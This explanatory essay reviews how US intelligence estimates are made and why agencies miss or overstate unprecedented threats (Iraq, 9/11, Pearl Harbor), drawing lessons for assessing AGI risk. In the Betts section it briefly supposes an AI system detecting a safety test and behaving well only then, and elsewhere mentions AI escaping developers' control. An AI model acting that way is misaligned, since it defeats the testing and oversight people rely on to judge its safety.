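# How well intelligence agencies judge unprecedented threats, and what their record implies for AGI risk

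## How national intelligence estimates are made and how they can be wrong

Part of an intelligence agency's job is to warn its government of dangers, and the hardest to judge are those without precedent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by most definitions an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, would be one. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a task force on AI. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies and is the president's chief intelligence adviser. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. How well can such bodies judge something that has never happened?

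Nobody can score judgments about AGI yet, but commissions, scholars and former analysts have spent decades studying earlier judgments of unprecedented events. Much of that literature covers three cases: the attacks of September 11, 2001, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, and US agencies' mistaken judgment in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The main document in the Iraq case was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a question. The agencies agree on the text together and record their dissents in it.

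### From request to publication

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2008 guide *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior executive branch officials, congressional committee chairs and senior military officers can request a national intelligence estimate (NIE). The National Intelligence Council (NIC), the body of senior analysts that drafts and coordinates the estimates, can also start one. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) authorizes the work.

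One of the NIC's officers then writes the terms of reference, which set out the questions, divide up the drafting and fix a schedule. The officer sends this paper to the agencies for comment. The framing of the question matters because it can assume part of the answer. When the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the Iraq estimate in September 2002, it asked about "the status of Iraq's programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, which assumed that Iraq had such programmes.

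The officer picks a lead drafter, usually an analyst. Experts in the agencies comment on the draft, and their representatives meet to argue over it. The CIA's clandestine service checks the human sources behind it, a step the agencies made mandatory only after the Iraq failure. The final draft goes to the National Intelligence Board, which is made up of senior representatives of the agencies and led by the DNI. Once the board approves the estimate, it goes to the president, senior policymakers, the intelligence committees of Congress and whoever requested it. Policymakers may request an estimate, but they are not supposed to help produce it. A CIA paper written before the DNI existed lists their exclusion from analysis and coordination among the safeguards of the process.

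An estimate can take from two weeks to more than a year to produce. The Iraq estimate took under three weeks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) puts it at four weeks, probably because it counts from the request. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months.

Insiders complain most about the coordination stage. John McLaughlin, who ran the estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down judgments. In a 2004 review quoted by the Congressional Research Service, senior intelligence officials found that NIEs rarely contain new analysis, because the drafters are usually the same analysts whose earlier papers the estimate draws on, and that NIEs include little outside opinion. This may do no great harm on a familiar subject,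 but on an unprecedented one there may be few earlier judgments worth compiling, or they may all rest on the same untested assumption. Agreement among many agencies is then weaker evidence than it looks.

An agency that disagrees can state its view in the text or a footnote. In the Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq's drones were meant for biological weapons. Opinions differ on how much dissent an estimate should include. A Cold War CIA paper argued that the agencies should agree as far as possible, since a policymaker can do little with a document full of loud disagreement on the main points. But if an estimate presents only the agreed view, the reader cannot tell how contested the answer was.

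Dissents also fail to reach readers. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) notes that some later intelligence papers left out this objection. Busy people also read only the key judgments, the main conclusions at the front of an estimate. McLaughlin conceded in 2004 that the key judgments on Iraq did not include enough qualifications, but insisted that anyone who read the whole estimate would have found plenty to debate.

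NIEs also cover only foreign developments and do not compare them with American capabilities or plans. That restriction would be awkward for a technology that American companies lead. The Congressional Research Service says estimates are most valuable where they draw on secret information or on trends that outsiders know little about. On broad questions, such as China's course over twenty years, they may be no better than the work of leading academics. The NIC has also shrunk. About 20 of its staff had left or lost their posts by July 2026, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

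Arguments about intelligence failure often rely on documents that carry much less weight than an NIE. One kind is raw reporting, the material that collectors send in (an informant's story, a phone intercept, a satellite image) before analysts have compared it with other evidence. Another is the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, often about the latest reporting. The presidential commission that investigated the Iraq failure read the Brief's articles on Iraqi weapons and, in its *Case Study* (2005), criticized the format. Short articles leave little room to express doubt, headlines leave none, and a run of daily items on one topic looks like mounting confirmation even when they all rely on a single source. So a president may have read in the Brief about a danger that the agencies never assessed together. A mention in raw reporting is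 even weaker evidence of what the agencies believed, since perhaps nobody had judged the report credible.

### Probability words and confidence

Analysts mostly express probability in words such as "likely" or "almost certainly", and readers do not agree on what the words mean. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates from 1952, discovered this after the board wrote in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

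Kent told the story in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", and proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take twelve. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that numbers gave false precision to matters of judgment. They had a point about precision, but when an estimate uses a vague word, each reader assigns it a different number. US agencies now have an official scale, on which "likely" covers 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" 95% to 99%.

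The confidence level in an estimate describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a probability are, not how likely the analyst thinks the event is. If a coin has come up heads in about half of a thousand tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, with high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, 50% may still be the best answer, but confidence is low, and a few tosses could change the estimate a lot.

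In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies gave both a likelihood and a level of confidence. They judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq would "probably" have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, they judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003 but gave no separate probability, so readers could easily take "high confidence" to mean "nearly certain". With AGI, readers could easily make the opposite mistake. Analysts might assign a substantial probability to some disaster but have low confidence in the figure because the evidence is thin, and readers might take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

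### Misses, false alarms and the threshold for warning

A miss is a failure to warn of something that then happens, and a false alarm is a warning of something that does not exist or does not happen. September 11 and the Soviet collapse are alleged misses, but people still dispute how much warning the agencies gave. Iraq in 2002 was a false alarm.

An agency can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. It could avoid every miss by warning of everything. How ready it should be to warn depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of the event, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of p × M, since it does damage only if the event occurs. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since it is wasted only if the event does not occur. Warning is the cheaper course when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which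 rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm (M = 99F), the threshold is F / (F + 99F), or 1%. An agency that follows the rule will then look wrong most of the time. Of a hundred warnings it gives at exactly 1%, about ninety-nine will be false alarms, and the harm it averts in the remaining case will equal the harm those false alarms cause. A single false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the agency was wrong to warn.

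The rule is hard to apply. M should include only the harm that a warning could prevent, so the case for warning is weaker if the government has no useful response. F can grow, because each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. Some false alarms also do great harm directly, as when the Iraq estimate became part of the case for a war. Others can stop governments from acting. In late 1990 US intelligence agencies predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely for that reason, but the ground fighting was over in days.

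For an unprecedented danger, the main difficulty is estimating p. Analysts have no record of past cases to help them tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%, and with a threshold of 1% the two lead to opposite decisions. Very large values of M cause a further problem. If a miss would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and almost any danger that someone can describe will exceed it. The rule then no longer separates serious warnings from fanciful ones, and governments have to compare particular responses and their costs.

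How bad a false alarm or a miss would be for the country is largely a political question, which is a reason for analysts to report p and let leaders apply the threshold and decide what to do. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 5% chance but writes "probable" because the stakes are high has made the leaders' decision for them and hidden the number they needed.

Agencies also adjust after their errors. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they found Iraq had been far closer than almost anyone had expected. The commission's *Case Study* describes that discovery as a major influence on the agencies' later view of Iraq, so the 1990 error contributed to the false alarm of 2002.

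### Wrong judgments and bad judgments

A judgment is wrong if events contradict it. It is bad if the reasoning did not fit the evidence that the analysts had, or could reasonably have got, at the time. A judgment can therefore be wrong without being bad, or right only by luck. Probabilities make judgments harder to assess, because an analyst who gives an event a 20% chance is not refuted when it happens. Events with that rating should happen about one time in five. Testing this requires checking many forecasts together for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A single event, such as the Soviet collapse, is not enough.

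Kent's own board made a famous error in September 1962, when it concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. According to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, US aircraft found the missiles the following month only because John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights. Kent later used the error in teaching, but he also defended the reasoning on the grounds that the evidence in September was weak, the move was out of keeping with past Soviet conduct, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had badly misread how Washington would react. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but it also shows a limit of their method, since anyone who predicts a government's behaviour from its past behaviour will miss the first departure from it.

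On Iraq, the commission thought the agencies had reached the wrong conclusion and had also done their work badly. It considered their suspicion that Saddam Hussein still had forbidden weapons a reasonable hypothesis, given his record. But it blamed them for coming to presume that the hypothesis was true, for treating contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception, and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

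Anyone who makes such a finding already knows the outcome, and that knowledge distorts the finding. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth measured it using President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Before the visits, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Afterwards, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

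Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that hindsight bias leads analysts to overrate the accuracy of their past judgments, policymakers to underrate how much they learned from intelligence reports, and people who conduct inquiries to think that events were easier to foresee than they were. The commission on Iraq called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of its own work. Investigators can reduce the bias by reviewing all the evidence the analysts had, including reports that pointed the other way, and asking what a careful reader would have concluded from it. They cannot eliminate the bias, because they already know the outcome and therefore which reports to look for.

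## Three explanations of why intelligence agencies fail

Investigators who agree that a judgment was bad often disagree about the cause. The institutional explanation is that agencies fail because of their own habits, structure and incentives. The inherent-limits explanation is that some failures are unavoidable because the evidence is ambiguous and the future is not yet settled. The political explanation attributes the decisive failures to the leaders who commission intelligence, put pressure on agencies and use the results. Most of the scholarship behind these explanations is about wars and terrorist attacks, so any lesson for AGI is an extrapolation.

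### The institutional explanation

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, makes the fullest case in *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the CIA and the FBI before September 11. She starts from the premise that an organization has to change when the world around it does. For US intelligence, that change came in 1991, when its main adversary, the Soviet Union, collapsed. In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), she argued that policymakers knew that the terrorist threat was growing and that the agencies needed reorganizing. Several commissions had urgently recommended reforms before the attacks, but policymakers could not get them through.

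Zegart blames three forces that had blocked reform for decades. Officials inside the agencies resisted it. Politicians and career bureaucrats rationally avoided a long fight over reorganization because they had little to gain from one. The American system divides power over the agencies among many people, which gives opponents of any change many chances to stop it. The old weaknesses therefore survived, and Zegart counts twenty-three occasions on which they kept the CIA and the FBI from disrupting the September 11 plot.

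This argument is less vulnerable to hindsight bias than most explanations of a disaster, because the commissions called for reform before the attacks. Hindsight may still affect which of their many recommendations look important now.

Official inquiries support parts of the account. According to an E-International Relations essay on intelligence failure, the 9/11 Commission found that the CIA compartmentalized information, that the CIA and the FBI were rivals, and that legal barriers limited what they could tell each other. The commission on Iraq blamed a presumption that most of the agencies shared. These findings call for different reforms, because bringing the agencies closer together might prevent another September 11 but also make another mistake like the Iraq estimate more likely.

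Critics reply that the agencies did adapt. Responsible Statecraft (2021) points to the CIA's counterterrorism centre, which brought together officers from different disciplines and offices without outside pressure. The CIA later set up a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden, well before most people had heard of him, and in early 2001 the agencies' annual threat assessment named terrorism, particularly by his group, as the most serious threat to the country. On this view, the agencies understood the danger and failed only to uncover the 9/11 plot. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long also disputed the "adaptation failure" explanation in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with Zegart.

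The twenty-three missed opportunities are weaker evidence than they look. Almost any large organization will turn out to have made mistakes before a disaster, and a list of them means little without a count of the opportunities the organization took. According to the blog Let Every Nation Know (2011), Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA official, similarly complained that Zegart treats particular tactical failures as proof that the whole system was broken. Zegart's own claim is more modest than her critics sometimes suggest. In a 2004 summary of her research, she wrote that nobody will ever know whether the attacks were preventable and that no organization is failure-proof, but that the agencies could have done better.

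If Zegart is right, agencies will tend to treat an unprecedented danger as a version of one they already have an office for. They would probably see AGI as a foreign weapons programme or a target for spies, since they know how to follow both. An accident at an American company, or an AI system that its developers could not control, would fit badly into that structure. Analysts might also be slow to learn what outside researchers had already published. The obvious advice is to give outside technical experts access to the same information and a real say in the conclusions, though her account also gives reason to expect the agencies to resist this.

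### The inherent-limits explanation

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evidence about a threat is usually ambiguous. There is too little of it, or there is plenty and it conflicts.
2. Analysts who report the ambiguity faithfully leave leaders free to follow their own preconceptions. Analysts who play it down mislead them.
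3. Remedies for one kind of error tend to produce another.
4. Reforms cost time and money, and they decay when leaders see no practical benefit from them.
5. Reform can therefore make failures less common but cannot eliminate them.

Few people who have worked with intelligence would deny the first premise. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the NIC, wrote that on international issues there is "often enough evidence to indict, rarely enough to convict" (quoted in AEI's *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*). The third premise is more controversial, and Betts defends it by reviewing the usual remedies.

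If analysts assume the worst about every threat, the government spends heavily on all of them and becomes less sensitive to the real ones. Leaders who hear several rival assessments can choose whichever suits their policy, and if they are not experts they will struggle to decide between experts who disagree. During the Vietnam War, the military agencies fighting it were more optimistic about its progress than the CIA, and Betts found that leaders tended to favour the optimists. If someone is appointed as a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues know that the objections are compulsory and may stop listening, even when an objection has merit.

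Betts's notes include examples of opposite errors. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, US decision makers gave too much weight to the latest raw reports and too little to the analysis. A rule that officials should trust the analysts would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm in 1973.

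The 1973 war also shows how a false alarm can contribute to a later failure to anticipate an attack. Israel's commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. When he was right in October, he could not persuade his colleagues. Reforms proposed after the war included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Betts lists an American counterpart for each proposal, yet US intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

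Advice about secrecy has reversed in the same way. After the Aldrich Ames espionage case, overseers urged new restrictions on sharing information, as Betts recalls in a passage discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). About a decade later, after September 11, reformers told the agencies to share more.

Much of the thinking about ambiguous evidence goes back to *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter of the Japanese attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Wohlstetter found that the US government had many of the pieces of information it needed to foresee the attack, which she called signals, but that they were scattered among several agencies. They arrived amid noise, a mass of reports that were wrong or pointed elsewhere, for example to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. It was easy to tell which reports mattered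 only after the attack. Bureaucracy also delayed some signals, and security rules stopped others from reaching people who could have used them.

In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling worried more about "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers, than about analysts misreading signals. He also noted that people tend not to respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, by which time it is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes his list of other sources of surprise, which includes procrastination and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

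In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed more generally that decision makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. A theory has more influence when the information is ambiguous and when the person is confident in the theory. Recent events also shape perceptions more than distant ones.

Some of this is quite reasonable. By Bayes's rule, a person should update as follows:

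new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose one analyst thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 99) and another thinks it has a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1). Both read a report with a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles their odds. The sceptic's odds rise to 2 to 99, or about 2%, and the other analyst's to 2 to 1, or about 67%. Both analysts have updated correctly, but the sceptic would need seven independent reports of that strength to think the danger more likely than not.

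In practice, analysts have to judge the likelihood ratio themselves, which makes Jervis's point more worrying. The sceptic may dismiss the report as noise while the other analyst treats it as strong confirmation, so the same evidence can drive them further apart. A report may also fit a rival theory equally well, in which case the ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's mind.

The inherent-limits explanation does little to explain any particular failure, which may have been avoidable even if some failures are inevitable. Zegart accepts that every organization fails sometimes, but she objects to Betts's remark that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, because she doubts that the American system was among the best. Betts does allow for ordinary incompetence. *Enemies of Intelligence* (Dujmovic, 2007), a CIA historian's review of Betts's book of the same name,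 lists negligence and gaps in coverage among what Betts calls the "innocent enemies" of good intelligence. Betts distinguishes these from "inherent enemies", which are limits of the human mind and of intelligence work itself. He thinks reformers concentrate on the innocent enemies and expect too much from dealing with them.

Betts's theory does rule out a lasting reform that prevents major failures without creating new ones. Israel is a useful test because its government and scholars wrote extensively about the errors of 1973. Hamas still surprised the country on October 7, 2023, a case that Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* examines. The attack shows that studying a failure closely may not prevent the next one, though one more surprise does not prove Betts right.

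If this explanation is right, evidence about AGI will settle less than people hope. An AI system that behaves well in a safety test may be safe, or it may have detected the test. Analysts who expect trouble and those who do not can both fit the result into their theories, and there is no earlier case to show who is right. Expertise may also help less than usual. Betts thinks experts are normally the better predictors but that "in unusual situations the nonexpert may do better". One of his proposals is to have a generalist known for exceptional thinking argue the case for discontinuity in every major estimate.

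The main advice, though, is to prepare for surprise instead of relying on forecasts. According to a Small Wars Journal article on strategic warning, some surprises will happen whatever the agencies do, so policymakers have to be ready for them. A government could, for example, practise its response to a serious AI accident without first agreeing on how likely one is.

Betts's original conclusion applies less well to AGI. He thought that countries would have to tolerate some disasters, but he was writing about failures that a country could survive and learn from. If an AGI disaster could be irreversible, tolerating it makes little sense, and preparation would have to include preventing some situations entirely. To decide which situations to prevent, a government would again need some estimate of the risk.

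### The political explanation

Betts believes leaders make the most crucial mistakes more often than analysts do, but he attributes this largely to psychology. Leaders are busy and find it hard to accept information that contradicts their assumptions. Supporters of the political explanation put more weight on motive. They argue that a leader who has already committed to a policy values an estimate mainly as support for it, so a more accurate estimate would not have changed the decision.

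Pillar argued this about Iraq in a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*. As the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, he coordinated all the agencies' assessments of Iraq. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no administration policymaker asked him for such an assessment until a year into the war. Pillar accepted that the weapons intelligence was flawed but wrote that "it was not what led to the war" (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq*). He argued that the administration had decided to invade for other reasons and then used the intelligence in public to justify the decision.

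In his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-policy relations and the problem of politicization* (2008), Rovner tried to explain when leaders behave like this. He compared several presidents' dealings with the agencies over Vietnam and Soviet nuclear forces, and compared the American and British governments before the Iraq war. According to his theory, which he calls the oversell model, a leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy and faces serious opposition at home needs help to win the argument. Intelligence agencies are valuable allies because the public assumes they know things others do not. The leader therefore has a reason to press them for a united and confident judgment that the evidence may not support.

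Rovner found that these domestic conditions strongly affected the likelihood of politicization, the bending of an intelligence judgment towards what its readers want. He found explanations based on organizations or individuals less satisfying. His cases are evidence about when leaders pressure analysts, but they do not show that most intelligence failures begin with such pressure. His model also gives little reason to expect pressure where no leader has a public commitment to defend.

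Leaders can also ignore intelligence without wanting to distort it. Stephen Marrin, a scholar discussed in the E-International Relations essay, argues that decision makers make their own assessments and are usually well aware of the issues. An agency's analysis then largely duplicates what they already think they know. This makes it less surprising that a correct warning can have little effect.

Most studies of intelligence failure look only at failures, which makes it hard to tell what would have made a difference. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl compares failures with successes. He concludes that a warning works when it is precise about a particular attack and reaches decision makers willing to act on it, and that more imagination and better analysis matter less. Before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, American analysts had presented information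 about the enemy. At Midway, Admiral Chester Nimitz was prepared to believe his intelligence officers, and the US Navy won. In the terrorist attacks Dahl studied, the lack of specific intelligence mattered about as much as the leaders' attitude.

The comparison makes Dahl's conclusion more convincing than a list of failures could. But it is hard to measure how receptive a leader was without looking at what the leader did, and a leader who acted on a warning will always seem receptive. Precise intelligence is also rare. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, cautions that intelligence is not meant to predict specific events.

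Dahl's finding is discouraging for a threat without precedent. Nobody can give the date of the first AGI disaster, and there may be no enemy planning it. Agencies might get precise intelligence about the theft of a powerful AI system, or about a dangerous project abroad. But a warning that AGI could escape human control would be much less specific, so on Dahl's account leaders would be less likely to act on it.

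Pillar and Rovner also predict how governments would use an estimate. A president who had promised to win a race for AGI would want to hear that the risks were manageable, and one who had promised strict controls would want to hear that they were grave. In either case, the agencies might give a more confident answer than the evidence supported. This is a practical concern because Clayton is both DNI and head of the AI task force.

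This explanation implies that estimates should be protected from the policymakers who receive them. For instance, the president's staff could have no say in the wording, and the agencies could finish their judgment before the White House announced a policy. According to a review of his book in The American Interest (2007), Betts has suggested appointing a member of the opposition party or a retired elder statesman as Director of National Intelligence, or creating new oversight bodies comparable to the Federal Reserve Board and the Government Accountability Office. But he rejected a fixed term for the post because he thought a president would need a good relationship with the director.

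Independence may make it harder for an intelligence agency to warn policymakers. Proctor (2024), a monograph on warning, lists "explicit warning" among an agency's duties, which means communicating a danger persuasively to those with the authority to act. An agency needs access and trust to do that, since a president can easily ignore an estimate from people he never sees. It may lose both if it keeps its distance.

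### What the disagreement turns on

All three explanations can be partly true of the same failure, but some of the disagreement is about facts. For September 11, the dispute is over whether analysts failed to think of such an attack, kept what they knew from one another, or adequately warned leaders who then did too little. For the Soviet collapse, people disagree about what the CIA told its readers and whether anyone could have foreseen much more from the same evidence.

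Betts judged that the agencies' conclusion on Iraq was "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available", while the presidential commission blamed them for how they handled that evidence. Accounts also differ on whether pressure from leaders changed what the agencies wrote, as distinct from what leaders said in public.

Another dispute is about how often agencies are right on less famous questions. Betts complains that failures are easier to see than successes, so a collection of disasters is a poor guide to overall accuracy. A good general record would make it harder to blame the way the agencies work, unless they did much worse on novel questions than on routine ones. If the reforms made after 2001 have lasted and improved the agencies' judgments, that supports Zegart's belief that reorganization can help. Betts expected such reforms to decay or to produce errors of a different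 kind.

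## September 11: was the attack unimagined, or imagined and not acted on?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist group, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. A ten-member commission reviewed some 2.5 million pages of documents, interviewed about 1,200 people and published its report in July 2004. In the executive summary, it said the most important failure was "one of imagination".

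The reasoning is in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter that lists four kinds of failure:

- Imagination: leaders knew that bin Laden was dangerous but did not grasp how many people he might kill or how soon, and nobody worked through the ways he might do it.
- Policy: the government knew how to prosecute individuals and how to punish hostile states, and al Qaeda was neither. Officials under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush thought an invasion of Afghanistan, where the group had its base, practically inconceivable.
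- Capabilities: the agencies took on al Qaeda with the tools of the late Cold War. Air defence planners watched for aircraft from overseas. The FBI's acting director learned only on September 11 that his own bureau had arrested an Islamic extremist who was taking flying lessons.
- Management: nobody took charge of cases that crossed borders. In January 2000 the CIA lost track of two al Qaeda suspects in Bangkok. They flew on to Los Angeles unnoticed, and both later took part in the attacks.

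A failure of imagination can mean that people did not take a possibility seriously, or did not work it through, when the available evidence allowed for it. Someone may still have thought of it. The 9/11 Commission itself wrote of suicide hijackings that "the possibility was imaginable, and imagined".

### Who had thought of a suicide hijacking

By 2001 the idea of using an aircraft as a weapon had come up many times. In 1994 Algerian terrorists hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 US agencies heard of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and of a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city, but could not corroborate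 either report. A September 1999 federal study on the psychology of terrorists, quoted by CBS News, described al Qaeda suicide bombers crashing an aircraft into the Pentagon, the CIA or the White House.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution. Clarke later told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies.

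The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, came close to describing the actual plot. In 1998 it warned that al Qaeda might hijack a commercial jet and slam it into an American landmark, according to The Smoking Gun's *FAA Warned Of Al Qaeda Hijack In 1998*. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios for an attack by bin Laden. The analysts judged it unlikely, "an option of last resort", because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. They were thinking mainly of Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh", who was serving a life sentence for plotting to blow up sites in New York.

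There was some evidence for this reading. In December 1998 the President's Daily Brief described a possible hijacking to free Rahman. The brief, in a copy posted by the Federation of American Scientists, also noted that no group directly tied to al Qaeda had ever hijacked an aircraft. But the FAA's analysts assumed that al Qaeda wanted what earlier hijackers had wanted. A year before the analysts wrote their paper, al Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa and taken no hostages. The CIA could have pointed this out, but it wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

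In the spring of 2001, the FAA briefed security officials at nineteen of the country's busiest airports. According to a book by John Farmer, quoted on 911plus, the briefing said that if hijackers meant to kill themselves in a spectacular explosion, "a domestic hijacking would probably be preferable". The September 11 hijackers did use domestic flights. Yet OODA Loop (2004) reported that in a presentation to airline and airport officials early that year, the FAA discounted the threat because it had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". The FAA's July warning to airlines did not mention suicide hijackings.

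Military planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards US and Canadian airspace, also considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon. They rejected it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The airliner in the scenario came from overseas, which would have left time to intercept it, whereas the September 11 hijackers took off from American airports.

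### The four steps nobody took

After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence spent decades developing methods to avoid another surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission found that almost all of these methods shared four steps. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center (CTC) had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks, and the Commission checked what it had done about aircraft at each step.

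1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack. The CTC never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and never looked at the problem from their side. The Commission believed such an analysis would soon have exposed the plotters' main difficulty, which was finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet.
2. Identify signs that would give the most dangerous attacks away. The CTC drew up no list of them. Terrorist suspects training on large jets, or trying to buy advanced flight simulators, would have been obvious candidates.
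3. Collect intelligence on those signs. Nobody told collectors to look for them. In July 2001 an FBI report raised the possibility of terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings the agencies gave.
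4. Adopt defences, or at least arrange for earlier warning. Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analysed the defences inside an aircraft or against one that terrorists controlled. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats and did not look for wider weaknesses.

The 9/11 Commission wrote that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried", though it allowed one important exception. Analysts had applied them to al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but al Qaeda carried out a different kind of unprecedented attack.

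Hindsight may have helped the Commission suggest flight training as a sign, since it knew that the hijackers had trained at American flight schools. But a few analysts could have worked out the need for a pilot without any secret information. An airline captain is unlikely to fly into a building because someone threatens him, so the terrorists would need one of their own at the controls.

Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists. Ten reports about aircraft among 10,000 warnings would be one in a thousand. Clarke's argument is a good reply to the claim that an alert analyst should have picked out the right report, and it is essentially Wohlstetter's point about noise.

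This argument is less convincing as a reply to the four steps, because they start from a possible attack and tell analysts which reports to look for. Few terrorist suspects try to learn to fly large jets. If the CTC had asked for reports of any who did, it would not have had to find them among thousands of vague threats. Someone would still have had to choose aircraft from the many possible means of attack, and the centre's 30 to 40 analysts were already spending most of their time on collection. But some defences, such as stronger cockpit doors, were useful against any hijacker and could have been worth paying for even if analysts thought a suicide hijacking very unlikely.

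### A nuisance or a new kind of threat

The Commission's other complaint about imagination concerned the scale of the danger. In July 1995 the agencies had produced a National Intelligence Estimate titled, according to Dawn, "The Foreign Terrorist Threat in the United States". They predicted attacks inside the country and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. They thought the greatest danger came from "transient groupings of individuals" without a strong organization. The Commission considered the estimate an excellent summary of what anyone knew at the time.

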